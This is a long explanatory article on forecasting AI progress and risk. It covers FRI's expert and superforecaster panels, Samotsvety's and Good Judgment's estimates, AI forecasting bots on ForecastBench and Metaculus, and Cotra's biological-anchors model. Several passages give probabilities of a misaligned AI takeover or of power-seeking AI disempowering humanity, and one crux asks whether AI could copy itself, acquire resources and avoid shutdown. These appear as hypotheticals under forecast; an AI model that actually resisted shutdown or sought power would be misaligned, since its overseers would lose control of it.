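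Individual forecasters, even good ones, failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend will continue. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation. For short-run questions with good data, then, a panel can't easily improve on Epoch AI's approach of extending a trend.

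FRI had also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust. It compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of risk by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. The accuracy scores therefore don't show whether the experts' 3% for AI extinction or the superforecasters' 0.38% is more credible. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

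### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In a separate survey, FRI asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

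FRI changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Percentages may make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while lightning strikes may make them think of very small ones. Karger demonstrated the strength of such comparisons by asking Rodriguez for the chance that an American's death would be from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that lightning causes about 1 in 300,000 deaths, Rodriguez raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of roughly 1 in 50,000.

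Researchers can check which format gives better answers about stings, but they can't do this for human extinction because nobody has a correct figure. An FRI employee, commenting personally, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be large. If switching to odds lowered the experts' estimates only tenfold, their 3% estimate for human extinction from AI would become 0.3%, which is below what superforecasters gave in percentages.

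### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament's participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since June 2025, FRI has tracked opinion through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), sending the same people a new set of questions, called a wave, each month. It plans to run the panel until 2028. At launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 AI policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

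FRI invited people who were prominent in their fields. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, mostly at leading universities, and 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. LEAP's experts are therefore harder to dismiss than the tournament's as people already worried about AI, though they still chose to take part. The public group consisted largely of people who had been active in earlier studies, and FRI weights their answers to match the US population.

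For most questions, panelists forecast a measurable quantity at a future date, such as the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI in 2030. They give a central estimate and a range of values with probabilities. Other questions are about when something will happen, or how large AI's effect on society will be compared with that of past technologies. Some questions come from answers to earlier open questions. For instance, FRI asked panelists to list AI's cognitive limitations, then turned the most common answers into forecasting questions for the next wave.

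Panelists also explain their answers, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. These explanations can reveal disagreements between panelists who gave similar forecasts. In the fourth wave, some panelists saw high company valuations and rapid data center construction as signs of a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in large revenues without more staff.

Profession explained little of the disagreement in the early waves. FRI compared the expert groups in pairs on many questions and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, where about 20 would be expected by chance. Economists were not clearly more skeptical than people in the AI industry. Disagreement was much greater within each group than between groups. Asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI, the most optimistic quarter of experts said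 at least 50% and the least optimistic quarter said at most 10%.

LEAP's short-run forecasts about AI have also been too low in at least one clear case. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a LEAP survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the panel had expected. A reader noted that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and each was worth almost seven points.

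### What the panel expected in spring 2026

The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and FRI reported it in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, while the public's answers barely changed.

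FRI also asked about AGI, which it defined strictly. The system must be commercially available, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2047.

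These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. For the overall chance to be 50%, the conditional probability has to be 62.5%, which it reaches in about 2057 if it rises evenly between the experts' dates of 2050 and 2065. This conversion is rough because FRI took the medians of separate answers, but someone who quotes 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI is about seven years too early.

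One of the wave's forecasts was also tested unusually quickly. Panelists forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026 at 80% reliability, a stricter measure than METR's usual 50% horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's year-end forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts'.

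Experts gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% horizon of 8 hours, and superforecasters gave 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. The horizon would reach 8 hours in early 2027 at METR's older doubling time of 196 days, or in October 2026 at the more recent 3.6 months. Both doubling times are for the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon may grow more slowly, but its growth would have to slow down a lot for it to reach 8 hours as late as 2030.

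### Vote shares mistaken for probabilities

In LEAP's first wave, FRI described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario fits best, so FRI used intersubjective resolution, in which a panel's answers settle the question. FRI asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert predicted that 28% would choose slow progress and 23% would choose rapid progress.

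FRI first reported these figures as a 28% chance of slow progress and a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025, readers objected that panelists had predicted vote shares, not probabilities. The table shows why the two differ. All three forecasters in it should expect 30% of the votes to go to the slow scenario.

| What the forecaster believes about 2030 | Expected vote for "slow" | Chance that "slow" wins the vote |
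|---|---|---|
| Opinion will certainly split, 30% for slow and 70% for moderate | 30% | 0% |
| There is a 30% chance that everyone votes for slow, and otherwise nobody does | 30% | 30% |
| There is a 60% chance that half vote for slow and a quarter for each other scenario, and otherwise nobody votes for slow | 30% | 60% |

No single figure describes the second forecaster's belief well. If FRI scores the squared error, the best answer is 30%, the average outcome. If it scores the absolute difference between forecast and result, the best answer is 0%, the more likely outcome. Panelists with the same belief could therefore give different answers if they understood the question differently.

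By early December 2025, FRI had corrected the report and its announcement, which now describe each number as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose that scenario. One of the report's writers had earlier defended calling the numbers the probability that reality best matches a scenario, arguing that the method relies on the wisdom of crowds. That interpretation is reasonable if almost everyone will agree when the time comes, as in the table's second row, but not if opinion is likely to split, and FRI had chosen a vote partly because people might disagree.

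The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the error by asking for the chance that more than half of panelists will agree. The answer is a probability, but of the result of a vote rather than directly of AGI. FRI plans to run the panel only until 2028, so it is also unclear who would vote in 2050.

Critics also disputed the slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, resolve most customer complaints and, in some modern homes, load a dishwasher. One critic thought this was close to AGI and objected that panelists had no option for less progress. FRI's staff replied that the scenario described what AI could do, not how widely people used it, and that the "best matching" wording also covered slower progress. They added that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

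The software part of the scenario no longer looks ambitious, since METR's latest 50% horizons are well above eight hours, though on tidier tasks. The critic still had a point about the design, because anyone who expected little progress had to vote for "slow", even if they didn't expect everything in its description. The options also suggest what a normal amount of progress is, and even the lowest one included capable household robots.

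### Conditional forecasts

When two groups disagree as much as the tournament's did, it helps to know what evidence would change their minds. FRI looks for this with conditional forecasts. A consistent forecaster's answers have to satisfy:

overall probability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

Here *c* is the chance of the event, *a* the probability of the outcome if the event happens, and *b* the probability if it does not. In FRI's example, a worried forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%. There is a 20% chance of an event that would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and without it the estimate would rise to 29.7%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, or 25%.

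In April and May 2023, FRI followed up on the tournament with a project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The skeptics were mostly superforecasters. Participants read background material, held video calls and looked for cruxes, which are questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe included both extinction and a permanent collapse of civilization. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, partly for reasons outside the project, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

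One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. FRI expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. Karger's figures for the skeptics help explain why. They would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found these abilities, but they saw only a 1% chance of that by 2030. A negative result would therefore lower their estimate by less than 0.01 percentage points, so they could expect to learn very little from the answer.

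The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that the next thousand years would bring one of a wider set of disasters, which included a halving of the population and very low well-being. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about speed, and events before 2030 would do little to settle it for someone who expects the change to take centuries.

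In a 2025 pilot, METR and FRI asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters conditional questions about whether AI that does AI research would speed up progress. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI would advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The questions measured progress in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. A developer that doubles its compute and halves the compute needed for a given result quadruples its effective compute.

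| Median probability of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Nearly all the convergence came from the superforecasters. For a single forecaster with their medians, the formula implies at most a 44% chance of AI reaching that level, since 0.44 × 18% accounts for the whole 8%. The experts' estimate hardly moved, which suggests that they either already expected such AI or didn't consider it strong evidence about an acceleration. Both groups considered success on METR's day-long research tasks uninformative because many of them already expected it by 2027.

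The groups still disagreed widely about how an acceleration would affect the world. They considered four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. Experts' median probability estimates were above 18% for every event, and superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. There were 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have been different.

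FRI has also asked experts and superforecasters to forecast biological risks from language models. Governments want to know which safeguards would help, but conditional forecasts can mislead them because governments may adopt safeguards when the danger is greatest. Suppose dangerous and calm decades are equally common, the chance of a deliberate epidemic without strict controls is 4% in a dangerous decade and 1% in a calm one, and controls halve the risk in both. If governments adopt controls in 90% of dangerous decades and 10% of calm ones, the chance of an epidemic is 1.85% in decades with controls and 1.3% in decades without them. An accurate forecaster would give the higher probability to decades with controls, even though the controls halve the risk. To learn what a safeguard does, FRI has to ask forecasters to compare the same circumstances with and without it.

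## Hired forecasting teams, platforms and AI forecasters

FRI decides what to ask its panels. A client who needs a particular question answered can instead hire a forecasting team, which is usually much smaller than a panel. Clients can now also use AI systems built for forecasting, and the best of these are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-run questions.

### Samotsvety's record

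The forecasting team Samotsvety began when Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland competed together on CSET-Foretell, a public forecasting platform later renamed INFER. They won in 2020 and 2021. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, their relative Brier score in 2021 was −3.259 (lower is better), compared with −0.889 for the second-best team and −0.267 for the platform's "Pro Forecasters".

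A relative Brier score is a forecaster's score minus other people's, so lower is better. Even in the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, the gap on a single question can't be larger than 2, so −3.259 must be a total over many questions. Part of the lead may come from answering more questions.

The founders later invited other forecasters with strong records, mostly from the public platform Good Judgment Open. Twelve members list their results there, and their Brier scores are 18% to 37% below the median. Samotsvety notes that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months.

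### A commission from question to number

In September 2022, Samotsvety answered two requests about AI. Lifland had mentioned in a book review that nearly everyone on the team took the danger from AI seriously, and a reader, Peter Wildeford, asked for numbers. Separately, the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, sent three questions about AGI. Samotsvety describes how the team produced its answers:

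1. The FTX Foundation supplied a definition. AGI meant AI that transforms the world about as profoundly as cheap AI able to replace all human labor would.
2. Most members had already read, or at least skimmed, a long report on the risk of AI seeking power by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy. They had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings.
3. Lifland sent out a survey, and 11 members gave their own probabilities.
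4. For each question, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers and combined the rest using the geometric mean of odds.

The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. To combine *n* forecasts by the geometric mean of their odds, multiply the odds together, take the *n*th root and convert the result back into a probability. Forecasts of 2%, 20% and 50% combine to about 15%, while their ordinary average is 24%. The geometric mean gives more influence to a forecaster who is confident that something won't happen. If the 2% forecast were 0.02%, a hundred times lower, the ordinary average would hardly change.

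| Question | All 11 members | The 5 who were not highly engaged in effective altruism before joining | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, if no catastrophe prevents advanced AI first | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, if no catastrophe prevents it first | 81% | 86% | 45% to 99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
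| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |

Restoring the trimmed forecasts of 3% and 91.5% would raise the takeover forecast only slightly, from 25% to about 27%. The conditions attached to the forecasts matter somewhat more, because the 81% for transformative AI assumes that no earlier catastrophe prevents it and the 73% for AGI does not. If "transformative AI" and "AGI" meant the same thing, the figures would imply about a 10% chance of such a catastrophe.

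Samotsvety published no reasons for these forecasts because its members were short of time. A client could see that one member thought takeover very unlikely and another thought it nearly certain, but not why.

A few months later, Epoch requested new timelines for a review of research on the subject. Members met on January 21, 2023, and eight gave forecasts. This time, AGI meant a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to unmask the AI and the human contestants try to prove they are human. The average forecast was 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The year by which each member thought AGI would be 50% likely ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041.

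In September, Samotsvety had given AGI a 32% chance by late 2042. Interpolating between its January figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 50% for the same date. The team attributed the rise to spending more time on the arguments, thinking more about AI progress year by year, and using the latest models. But it had also replaced an economic definition of AGI with a conversational test, which could explain some of the rise.

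The January update also gives intervals, which are easy to misread. The 95% interval for the year in which AGI becomes 90% likely runs from 2008 to 2320, so it starts 15 years before the meeting. Samotsvety calculated it from the spread of members' answers, so it shows how much they disagreed, not how uncertain the arrival of AGI is. Two members gave no year because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever becoming 90% likely. The published average of 2164 excludes them, so it is too early.

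In 2026, Samotsvety still invited consulting requests on its site, though most member profiles date from 2023. Its founders have other projects. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, and Sempere publishes Sentinel, which searches millions of news items for warning signs of global catastrophes and discusses them with skilled forecasters.

### Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's report

The company Good Judgment sells forecasts made by superforecasters. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment's superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and forecast AGI. Carlsmith had divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it. The superforecasters gave their own probabilities in May 2023.

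| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that plans and acts becomes feasible | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build safely than unsafely | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
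| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about what people would build, but much more confident that people would stay in control of it. Multiplying their six figures gives 0.2%, a fifth of the group's own estimate, because combining each forecaster's total gives a different result from multiplying the group's combined figures for each step.

They also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward their view, having found the written arguments not very persuasive and being unsure how much to defer to superforecasters on questions so far outside their track record.

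### The Swift Centre and Metaculus

The Swift Centre, a nonprofit, employs similar people. UnHerd describes its panel as a mix of Good Judgment Project superforecasters and professionals from the financial industry. The centre has worked with the UK government and Google DeepMind, and has run projects on AI security. Two members of Samotsvety also forecast for the centre, so agreement between the two groups would be weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no shared members.

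Metaculus is a public platform where anyone can forecast. For each question it shows a community prediction, a median of all forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. According to Metaculus, the community prediction has ranked among the site's top ten forecasters over every two-year period since 2016. Clients can pay for forecasts from its Pro Forecasters, whom it chooses for their accuracy and clear explanations of their reasoning.

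Metaculus's questions about AI range from when AGI will arrive to whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. Samotsvety based its 2023 definition of AGI on one of these questions. But Lifland gave Metaculus's AI forecasts little weight, because the platform rewards people for making quick forecasts on many questions. Lifland guessed that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting AI there had put in as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report.

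### Why skilled teams disagree about AI risk

Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of AI takeover by 2100. The superforecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by the same date. The questions were different, since a takeover counted even if few people died, while a catastrophe had to kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years but could come from people misusing AI.

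Other answers allow closer comparisons:

| Group | Chance of AGI | Chance of disaster if AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | 32% within 20 years, 73% by 2100 | 38% (existential catastrophe) |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 13% by 2070 | Over 1.5% (extinction by 2100) |
| Good Judgment's reviewers, May 2023 | 40% by 2070 | 6% (existential catastrophe by 2200) |

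Samotsvety gave AGI by 2042 more than twice the chance that the superforecasters gave it by 2070. Wording can't explain the gap, because the tournament's closing survey defined AGI in almost the same words as the FTX Foundation had. Wording does matter for other forecasts. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the same superforecasters gave a 50% chance by 2060 when the question was instead about an AI system that passes a two-hour Turing test and several other tests.

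Samotsvety and Good Judgment differ much less on Carlsmith's report. Samotsvety recalls that almost all its members put the chance of power-seeking AI disempowering humanity by 2070 at 5% or more, and many at 10% or more. Good Judgment's 1% estimate also requires the loss of power to be an existential catastrophe, which its reviewers thought 40% likely. Without that step, the estimate is about 2.5%. Samotsvety's estimates were therefore perhaps two to four times as high as the reviewers', compared with the twelvefold gap between 25% and 2.13%.

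Samotsvety's figures are imprecise because the group is small. If its members' log odds follow a bell curve, the range of their answers suggests that another 11 similar forecasters could easily have produced a figure for takeover anywhere from 12% to 45%. The tournament's figure is still well outside that interval.

How the team was selected is a more likely explanation. Samotsvety recruited some members through social connections and says this tilted the team toward effective altruism. The five members without a strong earlier connection gave takeover a 14% chance, still almost seven times the tournament's figure for catastrophe. If Lifland also dropped their highest and lowest answers, the 14% comes from only three people.

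Samotsvety had also spent longer on the subject than most superforecasters, and about five of its members had some expertise in AI. This may have made the team better informed, or exposed it mainly to arguments from people who were already worried. The team itself discussed this risk before its January update.

AI has since advanced faster than the tournament's superforecasters expected, which favors Samotsvety's timelines over theirs. This is much weaker evidence about the last column of the table, where they disagree about what happens after AGI arrives.

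### How ForecastBench compares people with AI

ForecastBench, run by FRI, tests AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so the systems can't have learned them in training. Each round has 500 questions. A program writes half of them from data series such as share prices and interest rates. The rest come from prediction platforms, including Metaculus and Polymarket, and forecasters can see the platform's price from ten days before the deadline.

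People and AI systems have answered different questions, so FRI adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. On a platform question, it subtracts the market price's own squared error. Repeating the price on the day forecasts are due therefore earns exactly zero, and doing better than the price earns a negative score. FRI then adds back the average difficulty and converts the result to an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

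In October 2026, Harford reported overall scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. Perfect forecasts score 100, and answering 50% to every question scores about 50. Someone who always gave a 68.9% chance to the outcome that occurred would match the superforecasters' score. The superforecasters' lead over the best AI system is about 0.0006 Brier points.

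The gap between LLMs and superforecasters had narrowed quickly. Early in 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, put it at 0.017 points, or about a year of progress. The paper projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. FRI's own panel gave later dates, with the median superforecaster expecting AI to beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

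In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi, the leader, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 41% of the time. The institute could not rule out a small difference in either direction.

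Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability. If this probability differs greatly from the market price, a model checks it and may change it. Bastani and colleagues found that this last check improved an earlier version's score by nearly 0.01 points.

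### Old forecasts and copied prices

Within days, Good Judgment disputed FRI's finding in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas in its paid work they discuss questions and revise their forecasts. It also complained that many questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, were unlike those that governments and companies ask.

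Its most serious objection was that AI systems might just be copying the market. FRI had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it was shown. In a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and it cited market prices as a main source in its explanations.

Good Judgment has a commercial stake in this argument because clients who trust AI forecasts may stop paying for its superforecasters. It reported that language models had not matched the superforecasters in its client work, but it gave no scores and acknowledged that the sample was small. Readers can check its objections to FRI's method independently.

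*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, examines the accusation of copying. The table shows the results for market questions in August 2026.

| Forecast | Index score |
|---|---|
| FRI's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Repeating the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
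| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

FRI's own models were barely more accurate than answering 50% every time when they couldn't see market prices. When they could, they would have done better to repeat the price than to adjust it. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. Good Judgment is right to worry that most AI entries copy the market, but copying alone can't explain Cassi's score. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

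When so many forecasters are tested at once, a few will look good by luck. After a correction for this, none demonstrably beat the market. Dominus argued that Cassi and the superforecasters should be tested separately because other people had singled them out beforehand. Their p-values were 0.004 and 0.017 respectively, which is fair evidence that both forecast better than the market price, but the superforecasters' result covers only 57 market questions.

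The old human baseline is harder to defend. FRI warned that its difficulty adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026. The published index also changes with the mix of questions, so scores from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, though none of their forecasts had changed.

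### Fresh human forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. In its tournaments, ten Pro Forecasters have three days to answer each question and can read and discuss each other's forecasts. The AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, forecast in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their performance on other questions, then compares them as a team with the professionals.

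On a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bot team's score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A negative score means the bots gave the actual outcome a lower probability. The last column below converts each average score back into a difference in probability.

| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability for the outcome, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
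| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, gives the newest result. The professionals' lead over the bots was far too small to be statistically significant. The same was true in spring, when the 95% interval for the bots ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

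In spring, the professional team did better than the bot team on 64% of the questions, according to Metaculus, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on the others, though there were too few questions of each kind for firm conclusions.

Metaculus sells its professional forecasters' services, so it benefits when humans outperform AI. But its comparison addresses two of Good Judgment's objections to ForecastBench by using recent human forecasts and letting the forecasters work together. Even so, the humans' lead over AI has nearly disappeared.

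The result holds only for well-built systems. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search the news, answer one standard prompt five times and combine the answers. One of these won the bot tournament in early 2025, but the best of them came 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Giving a model more time to reason helped in all eight pairs of bots that Metaculus compared.

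AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. On August 20, they held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, one of the companies involved, called such results closer to exhibitions than strict tests. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is that it can do a week of a forecaster's research in half an hour. For a question about an election in Ethiopia, Preseen's system read the official results in Amharic.

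### Conditional questions and forecasts of AI itself

Nearly all of these tests use questions that resolve within months and ask only whether something will happen, but clients often want to know what would happen if they acted. Alexander reported that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year ago. FRI is preparing a new test and experimenting with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

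Skilled people and AI systems also forecast AI progress poorly. In summer 2026, leading forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, during the year. AI has since solved one. A single surprise is weak evidence, but Alexander wrote that forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year.

Part of the reason may be that they give extra weight to the status quo. Metaculus's prompt for its own bots includes the advice that good forecasters do this because the world usually changes slowly. That advice suits most of the questions in these tournaments, but it could easily make forecasts too cautious in a field where capabilities double within months.

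## Open Philanthropy's own forecasting research

Open Philanthropy staff wrote the report that Good Judgment's superforecasters reviewed. Between 2020 and 2023, they published several long studies of when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The most influential was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft on biological anchors, which put the median arrival date at about 2050.

### Why a funder did the research itself

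Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* estimated that Open Philanthropy had $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety. How much of it to spend on AI, and how soon, depended on dates and probabilities that had to be estimated. Open Philanthropy (2022) said AI could be "extremely important" but that its timing and implications were uncertain.

Open Philanthropy had little literature to rely on. AI Impacts had surveyed researchers in 2016, but a survey gives dates without a model that readers can examine. Cotra needed to know how fast algorithms improve, but she knew of only two systematic studies. One, a 2013 paper by Grace, was mostly about tasks other than machine learning.

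### The compute needed for transformative AI

Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it everywhere it was profitable. She asked when a developer could afford the compute to train it as one large model. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives two reasons for focusing on compute: many successful algorithms were decades old and worked well only once researchers had more compute, and compute is easier to measure than data or ideas.

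The starting point was the human brain. Carlsmith had estimated that it performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. A middle value is 10¹⁵, from about 10¹⁵ synapses that each pass on one signal a second, at one operation per signal. Cotra assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient than the brain, so a transformative model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP a second to run. Training it would take:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples

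A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For reading, that is three or four words. The number of subjective seconds per example is the "effective horizon length", or how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It might be one second for playing a slot machine and ten years for founding a company.

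Cotra extrapolated from existing networks to get roughly 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon, which implies about 10¹⁴ examples. She had no way to measure the horizon, so she used three ranges for it. She also added three anchors based on other biological quantities.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
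| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by animals with neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

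The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. These weights come from Astral Codex Ten's account, while Epoch AI swaps the short-horizon and long-horizon weights.

Cotra estimated the computation performed over the course of evolution by multiplying about 10¹⁶ seconds of animal history by 10²⁰ animals alive at a time and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal, assuming that the average animal's brain computes about as much as a nematode's. The total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Her estimate for a human lifetime was 10⁹ seconds at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Because that is not much more than was used to train GPT-3, she raised the lifetime estimate by several powers of ten.

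### One path to a date

Take a horizon of 1,000 seconds, on the border between short and medium. Training then requires 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra's other inputs turn this into a date:

- In 2020, a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years.
- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years (2.5 in the table below).
- A developer will spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025, and the amount doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

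| Year | FLOP per dollar | FLOP needed | Cost of the run | What a developer would spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10³² | $625 trillion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 6.3 × 10³¹ | $39 trillion | $6 billion |
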